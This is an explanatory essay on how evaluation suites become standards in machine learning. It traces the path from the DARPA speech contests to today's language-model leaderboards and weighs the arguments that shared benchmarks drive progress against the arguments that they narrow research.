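# What happens to a research field when one evaluation suite becomes standard

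## How a shared test becomes a field's standard

Machine learning researchers mostly compare their systems by running them on the same *benchmarks*. A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule, called a *metric*, that turns a system's outputs into a number. An *evaluation suite* is a set of benchmarks and metrics that people run and report together. A suite or metric is a field's *standard* when readers expect authors to report it, whether or not an official body requires it. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) say that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark when a community of researchers adopts them as a shared way of comparing methods, so a test that only its inventor uses does not yet count.

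Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine. Nurses label 1,000 old messages. Developers get 800 of them as training data, from which their systems learn, and the hospital keeps the other 200 as the test set. Twenty of those 200 are urgent. The metric is accuracy, the share of test messages on which a system agrees with the nurses. System A finds 15 of the 20 urgent messages and wrongly flags 20 of the 180 routine ones, so it gets 175 right and scores 87.5 percent. System B calls every message routine. It gets 180 right and scores 90 percent, but it is useless because it finds no urgent messages. The hospital could add a second metric, the share of urgent messages found (75 percent for A, zero for B), and a second test set of messages in Spanish. It would then have a small evaluation suite and would have to decide which score to judge systems by.

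### From Pierce's complaint to the DARPA contests

Language and speech research had no common tests for its first decades. In 1964 three US agencies funding machine translation set up a committee, ALPAC, to judge what they were getting for their money. The committee, chaired by Bell Laboratories executive John R. Pierce, reported in November 1966 that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. Substantial US funding then ended for about twenty years, as Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC*. Research did not stop all at once, since projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s and several others had closed before the committee reported. The committee had also found no reliable way to measure translation quality. It ran its own evaluation, and it put practical methods for evaluating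 translations first on its list of research worth supporting.

Pierce attacked speech recognition research in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research, Liberman judges that the letter did even more damage than the committee's report. Pierce accused the field of living on glamour and deceit, and also criticized its methods. Pierce called the work "an experience, not an experiment", in which the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody gained any sure knowledge from it.

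Jelinek's group at IBM ran rival algorithms on the same training and test material and scored them automatically, with a metric fixed in advance. In the mid-1980s the idea reached the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), which draws on interviews with officials from the period, reports that the programme manager Allen Sears proposed in 1985 that groups compete for the best score on data they had not seen, with the grant going to the winner. Charles Wayne started a new DARPA speech programme in 1986 and held the first contest in 1987. Church and Hestness, in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019), think no other sort of programme could have won American funding at the time.

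Koch and Peterson describe the first contest as a surprise, with a statistical system from the firm BBN narrowly beating a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. They report that a year later, with five more teams competing, the statistical approach won decisively. The test documents suggest that the 1987 comparison was much looser than this account implies. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) let each site use its own scoring software. The follow-up, *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988), records that BBN reported on 100 recorded sentences from four speakers to whom its system had been able to adapt, while Carnegie Mellon reported a month later on a different 100 sentences from ten speakers. The two sites did share a set of scripts, 90 sentences in all, which three visiting speakers read aloud at both. The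 National Bureau of Standards, where Pallett worked, began distributing a standard scoring program in October 1987. It first set one collection of 300 recorded sentences for both kinds of system in June 1988, about fifteen months after the first comparison.

A contest of this kind, in which many teams' systems face the same new test data, is a *shared task*. The general arrangement behind it has the name *common task framework*, and Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science*, lists three ingredients:

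- public training data, in which each item comes with its correct label;
- enrolled competitors, who all try to learn from that data a rule for predicting the labels;
- a scoring referee, who runs each submitted rule on hidden test data and reports the score automatically.

The Bureau, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), refereed DARPA's tests and held back part of the recorded speech for later rounds. NIST still does this kind of work. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new programme that scores AI models on test data their developers have not seen.

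### Four routes to becoming standard

DARPA could impose a test on its contractors because it paid them. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, credits the agency's conferences with raising the stakes, since they required systematic evaluations throughout long programmes. Liberman points out that the tests also helped DARPA, because slowly rising scores gave it proof of gradual progress and helped it argue for stable budgets during decades when no great product had yet appeared. But Liberman adds that speech and language researchers came to work this way even where no funder demands it, so something other than money must keep a standard going after a funder has started it.

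Peer review helps turn a shared test into a standard. Church and Hestness recall a time when reviewers in computational linguistics gave high grades to papers from their own school of thought and low grades to everyone else's. Numerical results offered a way out of this dispute. Evaluation sections were unusual in the early 1990s, but ten years later most papers had one. Church and Hestness have reservations about the change because they think reviewers now tend to value numbers more than insight. Koch and Peterson likewise conclude that a record score became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major machine learning venues. An author who distrusts the usual metric therefore still has a strong reason to report it.

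Published results on a test give researchers a reason to keep using it. The report of the 1988 *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* (1989) describes groups that could compare a system only with its own earlier performance because there were no agreed test sets. Face recognition had the same problem until the 1990s, when, according to Raji and colleagues, a government programme called FERET supplied a common database and protocol. Once a hundred papers have reported scores on one test set, the next author can compare a new system with all of them by running it once. A better test has no earlier scores, so someone has to rerun the old systems on it, which is possible only if their code still exists.

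Computer buyers in the late 1980s had a similar problem, because each manufacturer published figures for whichever programs it liked. SPEC, a suite founded in 1988, was the solution. Church and Hestness describe how it specified a broad collection of programs and had manufacturers report one number, the geometric mean of their machine's speed-ups over a baseline machine. Buyers could still look at the results for each program, but the single number let them rank the machines.

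Software is the least visible of the routes. A researcher with a deadline will usually choose the suite that already runs. The Bureau's scoring program combined the most attractive features of the programs that contractors had submitted, and it settled many small questions that nobody would want to reopen. One was whether "San Diego" counted as one word or two. The official word list had one, BBN's system produced two, and the difference muddied the scores until there was a convention. Donoho describes a later stage of the same process, in which researchers share scripts that run a baseline system or compute the score, so that joining in only requires the skill to download the scripts and improve on them.

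A poor metric can become standard by any of these four routes, provided it came early, costs little to run and has the backing of someone who awards grants or reviews papers. Each new result then strengthens its position by giving later work more to compare against. There is little formal standard-setting to check this process. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance that ran until March 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", and it left their adoption voluntary.

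### What a score is supposed to measure

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. System B's score of 90 percent correctly reports how many labels matched, but it does not measure how well the system sorts urgent messages from routine ones.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow from the theory of psychological testing and attach validity to the conclusion someone draws from a score, where others attach it to the test itself. A score supports a conclusion only together with certain assumptions, and the bolder the conclusion, the more assumptions it needs. The most modest conclusion concerns fresh items of the same kind. Write $\ell$ for the penalty on a single item, here 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The error of a system $f$ on $n$ test items, and the error to expect from it on new items,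 are

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)].$$

Here $x_i$ is a message, $y_i$ is the nurses' label for it, and the expectation is over the whole population of messages. For System A, the first quantity is 25 out of 200, or 12.5 percent. This is a fair estimate of the second quantity if the test messages are independent of the system, drawn at random from one population, and numerous enough.

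Statistics alone cannot support claims broader than $R$. Drawing conclusions from $R$ about performance on other benchmarks for the same task, and then about the task in general, requires evidence that the data and the metric represent that task. Freiesleben and Zezulka's main case is ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, which counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the system's five guesses. Under that rule, however large the test set, a system could receive full marks for guessing the correct breed of dog along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan.

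Validity can also decay. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A metric that tracks quality well among systems built without regard to it may track quality badly among systems selected for high scores on it. In the hospital example, accuracy ranks genuine attempts at the task reasonably well until a developer notices that labeling everything routine scores highest. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists the law among critics' objections to benchmarks, along with gaming, overfitting and narrow research aims.

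### Four effects to keep apart

These objections often run together, although they call for different evidence.

*Test-set overfitting* means gains on one set of test items that do not appear on fresh items of the same kind. Suppose a team tries fifty small variants of System A on the same 200 messages, and none is truly better than the original. Luck alone commonly moves a score on a test of that size by about two points, so the best of the fifty might well reach 91 percent. Its expected score on 200 new messages would be only about 87.5 percent. In the notation above, $\hat{R}$ has gone down and $R$ has not changed. Pallett had already noted in 1987 that extensive reuse of the test sentences "constitutes training on test material", and that some of the systems' grammars had been fitted to a pool of sentences that included the test items. A referee with hidden data is meant to prevent this.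 Machine learning largely gave up that protection. According to the preface to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, practitioners took test sets that statisticians would have locked in a vault and "put them on the internet". Finding out whether this did harm requires collecting new test items and running the old systems on them.

*Metric overfitting* means gains in a score without matching gains in the quality it stands for. New test items do not expose it, since System B would score about 90 percent on any new batch with the same mix of messages. Exposing it takes a separate check on quality, such as asking the nurses which system helps them. BLEU, the score that dominated machine translation for two decades, is suspected of this problem.

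A shared test may also narrow what researchers choose to work on, even if its scores are sound. For example, a team may drop a good way of explaining to nurses why a message looks urgent because it doesn't improve the team's accuracy score. This effect isn't visible in the scores, so the evidence has to come from what people publish and what they abandon. That evidence is always somewhat speculative because it involves guessing about work that nobody did.

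The last effect is *late recognition of flaws*. If everybody relies on one instrument, they have no second measurement to compare it with, and a fault could go unnoticed for years. The early DARPA tests are a small counterexample. After the October 1987 meeting, a researcher named Hunt simulated the scoring method and found that it could be badly wrong. The program looked for the alignment between a system's output and the correct sentence that had the smallest total penalty. It tended to pair a word the system had left out with a word it had wrongly added, and to count the two as one substitution. For a simulated recogniser that got only 19 percent of words right, the method put the rate of omitted words at 0.16 percent, when the true rate was 26.9 percent. For accurate systems the bias was slight. Pallett published the finding in the notes to the June 1988 tests. Having many users of one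 program may have helped expose the fault quickly, but the organisers still used the method in those tests. The delay before a flaw becomes known and the delay before practice changes therefore need to be measured separately.

Researchers hold roughly three views on shared tests. Donoho and, with more reservations, Hardt think a shared test drives progress. Critics who draw on histories like Koch and Peterson's, or on the objections of Raji and colleagues, think a single standard narrows research and hides error. Others think a standard is safe only if people keep testing the standard itself and renew it when it fails, a position close to Freiesleben and Zezulka's demand for evidence behind every inference.

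## The case that a shared test drives progress

DARPA first wanted common tests to protect against the deceit Pierce had complained about. In a 2011 talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Liberman said the tests turned out to be extraordinarily good at helping engineers communicate. In the talk's abstract, he suggests that their most important effects may be lower barriers to entry and faster exchange of results.

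### Small gains that add up

A common test lets its funder track progress over time and lets newcomers compete. Someone with no reputation or famous supervisor can download the training data and submit a system, and if it beats a large laboratory's, the referee's program will report that result. Donoho praises this as "efficient and unemotional judging". Supplying the data was often harder than judging the systems. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes recordings and texts to researchers, was founded in 1992. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the consortium's founders were responding to a shortage of shareable data that was holding the field back.

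Donoho reports three lessons that Liberman drew from decades of such contests. Error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off, at a point that depends on the task and data quality. Most progress comes from many small improvements, so even a 1 percent change can be worth celebrating. And people reuse shared data in ways nobody expected.

Suppose a speech recogniser gets 40 percent of words wrong and the field removes a tenth of the remaining errors each year. No single year looks like a breakthrough, but after ten years the error rate is about 14 percent. Researchers can only build on gains this small if they can measure them. That requires a shared test, because two laboratories' private test sets may differ in difficulty by far more than a point. The test also has to be precise enough to detect the gains. Chance moves a score on the hospital's 200 messages by about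 two points, and the hospital would need roughly 4,400 messages to reduce that to half a point.

Donoho calls the combination of prediction and common tasks the "secret sauce" of machine learning, and credits it with automatic translation, fingerprint unlocking and voice recognition on phones. He even claims that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that used the framework systematically. He also thinks that a winning system is nearly ready for use, because the contest has already tested it. But in his main example, Netflix paid $1 million for the best predictions of its users' film choices and, as he concedes in a footnote, never put the winning algorithm into service.

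### Why Hardt thinks benchmarks worked

Moritz Hardt makes a more guarded case. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt lists critics' charges, including biased data, exploited annotators and an advantage for big companies, and agrees that "All of this is true." Hardt still argues that progress in artificial intelligence is real and came mainly from people competing on leaderboards, so benchmarks must have worked in some sense. Statistical theory does not explain how, because its guarantees no longer held once the test sets were public. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and many of them rest on numerous unpublished runs. Hardt concludes that something else must have kept the results useful.

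Hardt answers that a system's accuracy changes from one dataset to the next, even when the two are similar, but the order of the systems mostly stays the same. Hardt's group built a dataset called ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size and number of classes but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the popular designs of the period ranked in exactly the same order on both. Hardt therefore calls model rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. In the notation introduced earlier, a field can tolerate an $\hat{R}(f)$ far from $R(f)$, as long as $\hat{R}(f) < \hat{R}(g)$ whenever $R(f) < R(g)$.

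Some faults in a test hurt every system alike, which helps to explain why an order could survive them. Suppose the nurses mislabel one message in ten at random. A system whose true accuracy is $a$ will then score

$$0.9a + 0.1(1-a) = 0.1 + 0.8a.$$

Labeling errors can make a benchmark's scores wrong but still leave systems in the right order. For example, a system that should score 87.5 percent might get 80, while one that should score 80 gets 74. Hardt's group has proved that when annotators are unreliable, it is best to collect only one label per item.

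But this only works for faults that affect all systems equally. A ranking can replicate perfectly and still be wrong for the hospital, as with System B's lead over System A. Hardt's evidence is therefore a much better response to the worry about test-set overfitting than to the worry about metric overfitting.

On this view, the benchmark is the only rule researchers have to follow. Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing Hardt's phrase, call this the "iron rule", under which a new algorithm gains acceptance mostly by beating the best existing score. They count the 2024 Nobel Prize awarded to John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, who led the work on the protein-structure program AlphaFold, as the first for benchmark-driven research.

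### Unequal preparation and the proposed remedy

Hardt thinks language models have upset the conditions that kept rankings stable. Teams competing on ImageNet trained on the same pictures, whereas developers of language models train on whatever they can collect, mostly from the web. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most of these developers publish no figures on how much their training data overlaps with the tests, and that outsiders cannot measure the overlap without that data.

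A model can also have practised a type of question without having seen the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, treat this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and tried to measure its effect. They took 56 base models, which have not yet had training in following instructions, and tested them on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). They then fitted the equation

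$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the amount of computation used in the model's main training, $c_e$ is the amount below which models only guess, $r$ is the score from guessing and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training (*fine-tuning*) on the relevant kind of question, and the lead shrank to about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

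That result alone might have another explanation, so the researchers also tried to produce the lead artificially by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the two tasks. The copies outscored the originals by about 9 and 22 points. Fine-tuning both groups equally then removed the gap.

Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. The extra training raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs the same way on average, up from about 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

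The remedy may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) models a contest in which developers can spend money on raising their scores without improving the underlying model. Under current rules, the contest has no Nash equilibrium (a state in which no developer would gain by changing strategy alone). With standard tuning before the test, and under mild conditions, the contest has exactly one equilibrium, in which models rank by their underlying quality. This is a theorem about idealised developers, and nobody has yet observed how real ones would respond.

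The procedure can be difficult to carry out because fine-tuning costs money, many newer benchmarks come without training data, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. The largest model in the experiment had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems have. The procedure also measures what a model could do after adaptation, so a hospital that plans to install a model without adapting it should care about the ordinary test score instead.

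After equal training, a single factor accounts for 86 percent of the variation in scores, up from 70 percent, and that factor rises with the computation spent on training. Developers may learn little from benchmarks that agree this closely beyond which model was trained with the most computation.

### Adding up many tasks

Developers now expect one model to handle almost any task, so evaluation suites combine dozens of tests into one ranking. Suppose a suite ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on tasks 1 and 2, and B beats A on task 3. A's mean rank is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or 1.33, and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Then two weak models, C and D, join the ranking. They place below both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on task 3. A's mean rank becomes (1 + 1 + 4)/3, or 2, while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads.

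| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean rank, A and B only | Mean rank, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | – | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | – | 3.67 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and A still beats B on two tasks out of three. A developer could cause this on purpose by entering a few poor models of the right kind.

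Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, trace the trouble to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three of each, no method of combining the tasks' rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

- it gives an answer for every possible pattern of rankings;
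- if every task puts one model above another, so does the final ranking;
- no single task dictates the result;
- the order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Ranking by average place breaks the last condition. Using only head-to-head comparisons would keep A ahead of B, but it can produce a cycle. In a nine-task example from Zhang and Hardt, the first model beats the second on six tasks, the second beats the third on seven, and the third beats the first on five.

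Averaging the scores themselves avoids the problem with C and D, but it gives more weight to tasks whose scores are more spread out, whether or not those tasks matter more. Suppose A leads B by 80 to 70 on one yes-or-no task and trails by 60 to 66 on a second, so A's average is 70 and B's is 68. If someone replaces half of the first task's labels with coin flips, the scores on that task move towards 50, to 65 and 60. A still wins that task, but its average is now 62.5 and B's is 63, so B ranks first.

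Zhang and Hardt searched for the changes of these two kinds that would most disturb the rankings in 18 existing benchmarks. The more a benchmark's tasks disagreed, the more its ranking could move. On OpenLLM, which has six varied tasks, added label noise could shift one model by about 85 places in a table of 100. On SuperGLUE, whose tasks resemble one another, the worst shift was about 9 places among 28 models. These are worst cases found by an algorithm that could replace up to 99 percent of a task's labels, so they don't show how often rankings move in ordinary use. But label noise could still shift a model on OpenLLM by about 45 places when every task kept at least half its labels.

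If tasks really rank models differently, there may be no best model overall, only a best model for a given use. Train-before-test partly addresses this problem, because when tasks agree after equal training, the overall ranking depends less on how their scores are combined.

### Models as judges

Hardt calls the last problem existential. As models become more capable than the people who evaluate them, researchers increasingly use other models as judges, and those judges give their own output higher grades. Statisticians have proposed a correction. A judge grades thousands of answers, and people grade a few of the same ones. Researchers use the differences between the two sets of grades to estimate the judge's bias, then subtract it.

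In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied how much human grading a machine judge can save. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction of the judge's grades is worth no more than doubling the number of human grades. A team with 500 human grades and unlimited machine grades would do no better than a team with 1,000 human grades. In experiments, they found even smaller savings. A machine judge can therefore help most with models weaker than itself, which researchers are seldom trying to rank.

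### Reasoning from the winners

Donoho's evidence is a list of successes that leaves out fields that adopted a common task and stalled, and fields that advanced without one. A common task also needs plenty of labelled data and answers that a program can score, and a field that has both is easier to make progress in anyway. The history of speech recognition can't show how much the shared tests helped, because DARPA's contests came with new money and computers kept getting faster. The steadily falling error rates that Liberman cites were measured on the shared tests themselves, so they can't show that the gains were worth having.

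Hardt acknowledges this weakness, calling the success of benchmarks "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson". ImageNot is stronger evidence than hindsight because it was a new experiment that could have failed. But it compared designs that had become prominent when prominence depended on ImageNet scores, so it provides no evidence about designs that researchers dropped after a poor ImageNet score or never built.

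The claim about rankings is the easiest to refute. It would fail if fresh data regularly put the leading systems in a different order. The claim about accumulating gains would be weaker if scores kept rising while users or expert judges noticed no improvement. Testing Donoho's causal claim requires comparing fields that adopted common tests at different dates, using a measure of progress that none of them had competed on. The claim would be doubtful if most fields did not progress faster after adoption. It would also be weaker if a method eventually won after years in which low scores had kept its supporters from publishing papers and winning grants, because the shared test would then have delayed the progress it later recorded.

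## The case that a single standard narrows research

In machine learning's early decades, a paper on a new algorithm often included a *learning curve*, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. The curve showed which of two methods learned more from little data, even if both ended with the same score. Koch and Peterson report that tables of accuracy scores have largely replaced these graphs. They see this as one sign that the field, which had judged work by several values, came to judge it by predictive accuracy alone.

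### From several values to one

Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways for a science to judge its results. In *organic* evaluation, researchers decide slowly, through peer review, citation and use, and weigh accuracy against simplicity, cost, explanatory power and much else. In *formal* evaluation, someone chooses one or two measurable values in advance and everyone gets a quick answer. Until the late 1980s, AI had only organic evaluation, which worked badly because rival schools could not agree on what made a theory good. DARPA's contests then introduced formal evaluation.

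Other values survived for another 25 years. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as test results. The leading mathematical theories of learning linked accuracy to economical use of data and computation, or to the simplicity of the model. Several families of methods were popular in turn, including decision trees, which people can read and check, and support vector machines, which came with mathematical guarantees. None was much more accurate than the others.

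In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below any rival's. Its design was close to one that Yann LeCun had published in 1989, but graphics processors let its builders use 60 million adjustable parameters, up from about 10,000. Other researchers concluded that bigger networks with more data would score higher. Koch and Peterson argue that once a record score had become the main evidence of a contribution, the safest career move was to adjust or enlarge the current best system. A larger network is harder to explain and needs more data and electricity, but accuracy scores don't measure any of that. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation at least guarantees some improvement, while nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough. Koch and Peterson call the result a *monoculture*,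 after the farming of a single crop.

Koch and Peterson base their account mainly on archives and 45 interviews with researchers, executives and officials. To check it, they searched 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues for keywords belonging to five approaches, and estimated how fast new papers on each approach appeared. The rate for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, rose sharply in 2013. The rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share shrank as the field grew quickly. This is a weaker finding than "monoculture" suggests, because researchers kept publishing about as much on the older methods as before. The counts also don't show why nearly all newcomers to the field chose deep learning, so Koch and Peterson rely on their interviews to explain that.

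In the 2024 version of the paper, benchmarks created the conditions that let deep learning take over the field. A later version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a "symbiosis" in which each influenced the other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and the opacity of those networks made it harder for reviewers to judge them by anything else. If so, the narrowing would be difficult to reverse, because reviewers who wanted to weigh a method's explanatory power would have little evidence to use.

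Koch and Peterson write that the field's most dramatic progress came after researchers gave up control of their own agenda, and largely because they did. They don't say that this was a bad bargain, and they think it's impossible to answer whether a monoculture produces more or less knowledge than free exploration.

### Fewer datasets, often borrowed

Bernard Koch had already tried to measure narrowing directly. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, took their data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked machine learning papers to the datasets they used. Their main analysis covered 133 tasks, such as face recognition, with 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If researchers on a task use $n$ datasets, and use dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times,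 the coefficient with a correction for small samples is

$$G_s = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 when they use only one. Suppose there are four datasets for sorting hospital messages, and researchers have used them 24, 10, 4 and 2 times. The differences between pairs add up to 72, and the formula counts each pair twice, which gives 144. The coefficient is then 4/3 × 144/320, or 0.60.

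That was also the median for a machine learning task in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the hospital example, a rise of about that size would change the counts to 28, 8, 3 and 1.

Researchers also often used datasets made for other tasks. In the median task, these accounted for 58 percent of dataset use, although most of the different datasets used had been made for the task itself. Only about 7.5 percent of papers on generating images used a dataset designed for that purpose. One reason, Koch suggested in an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), is that an author may know of a more suitable dataset but need a famous one for the paper to look legitimate. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

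Concentration grew more slowly in language research, and in some versions of the statistical model the trend reversed. The median language task borrowed datasets only 27 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent in computer vision. But the study counted datasets, not metrics. A field can use many datasets and still score nearly all of them with one metric, as translation researchers did with BLEU.

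Some concentration is harmless or even useful. Many people have to use a benchmark before anyone can tell whether it is any good, and few organisations own medical records or logs from self-driving cars. Koch told AIhub that the study did not show that distorted progress or wasted money was occurring, only that the conditions for either were present.

### Winning the lottery

A good method may succeed only if its field happens to have chosen tasks that suit it. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the average scores of about 55 language models using different selections of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first, and the top three were different nearly every time. Rankings also depended on the choice of tasks in Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs. Leaving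 out one task, which involves nested operations on lists of digits, gave first place to a model that had not been in the overall top three.

The aftermath of the contest matters more for the direction of research. People tune the winner, share its code and build on it, so its lead grows, while nobody spends the same effort on the method that lost. Someone with a new approach must then compete against a method that has been refined for years. Dehghani and colleagues cite GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Seven of its eight tasks involve matching two or more pieces of text. This suits the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, because it can relate each word in one text to each word in the other. All the papers they checked on improving Transformers, each with more than 500 citations, reported GLUE scores. They think researchers might have done more with rival designs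 if GLUE had used other, equally plausible tasks.

The SuperGLUE result is also partly reassuring, since about 49 of the 55 models never came first on any selection of four tasks. The choice of tasks decided the order within a small leading group, where the differences may have been slight. Nobody has measured how much research effort follows a lucky win. Dehghani and colleagues also credit shared benchmarks with enormous progress. They note that research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, has no agreed set of tests, so authors can choose the ones on which their own method does well.

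### Tests of everything

Raji and colleagues are mainly concerned with what people think a high benchmark score means, which is a question of construct validity. They compare ImageNet and GLUE to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that is supposed to display everything in the whole wide world but is divided into arbitrary categories, such as a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall. They argue that designers of a test of general language understanding should choose its tasks based on some account of what understanding involves. GLUE's designers instead informally surveyed their colleagues, received about 30 proposals, and dropped those with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words built for another purpose, and 45 percent of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, compared with about 1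 percent from China.

A high score on such a collection is good evidence of skill at the tasks in it. Labelling the collection "general" makes it a target for everybody, including researchers working on quite different problems. Raji and colleagues see an early case in the 1960s, when chess was a favourite measure of machine intelligence. Researchers concentrated on searching deeper through possible moves and countermoves, which won games, and neglected other problems and approaches.

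The habit has outlasted both benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that many recent benchmarks are presented as broad measures of knowledge or reasoning, although most of their questions are about science and technology, especially mathematics.

Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for specific, well-defined jobs rather than build a larger general one. They would study broader abilities by analysing a system's errors, checking its results separately for different groups of people, or removing one component at a time to find out what each contributes. The hospital could use all of these methods to learn which urgent messages System A misses and why.

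### Proposals from 2026

In two position papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, researchers propose changing how the field rewards research. In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) borrow the term *exaptation* from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and became useful for another. For instance, bones from the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Ideas can be reused in the same way, but only if someone keeps working on them while they score badly. The long short-term memory network, a neural network for sequences published in 1997, was out of fashion for about a decade while researchers preferred support vector machines, but it later powered voice assistants. Lotfi and colleagues also think that benchmarks delayed neural machine translation, though they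 accept that benchmark results eventually showed its value.

They propose that conferences rank submissions in several ways, perhaps by novelty and by test scores, accept the best papers from each ranking, and draw lots between submissions that are nearly equal. They also want funding and publication venues for exploratory work, for a limited time and with a later review of the results. They consider these changes most urgent in AI safety. People can agree on whether a photograph contains a bird, but not yet on what would make a system safe or aligned with human values, so an early benchmark could entrench whichever definition came first.

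One of their own examples counts against their argument. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, did not claim that its images were better than those from existing methods. A reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

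Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, proposes a different kind of evidence. A researcher would state an idea about how a system works, derive a *signature* (a pattern that should appear if the idea is right) and design an experiment to look for it. Suppose the idea is that a language model sticks more closely to the topic of a longer prompt. The signature is that prompt and answer become more similar as the prompt gets longer. The researcher could test this on a few open models with prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and include an older type of network in which the effect should be absent. Reviewers would ask whether the result could have contradicted the idea, and would not demand a record score or a larger model, so small laboratories could afford the work.

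Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges that researchers may adjust an experiment of their own design, even unconsciously, until it confirms the explanation they favour, but argues that clear predictions and negative controls can make it as rigorous as a benchmark. However, common tests became popular partly because Pierce and others had lost faith in experiments that each researcher designed alone. Reviewers would also have to be good at spotting weak controls, and Church and Hestness recall that reviewers behaved badly when they had no numerical results to limit their discretion.

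### What else could have narrowed the field

Deep learning may have spread simply because it worked. In a 2017 award speech, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared it to alchemy because nobody could explain why its methods succeeded. LeCun replied that sticking to methods with a good theory when others work better was like looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is there. A field is right to drop inferior methods, and the successes that Koch and Peterson list, such as tumour detectors that outperform pathologists, matter outside benchmark contests.

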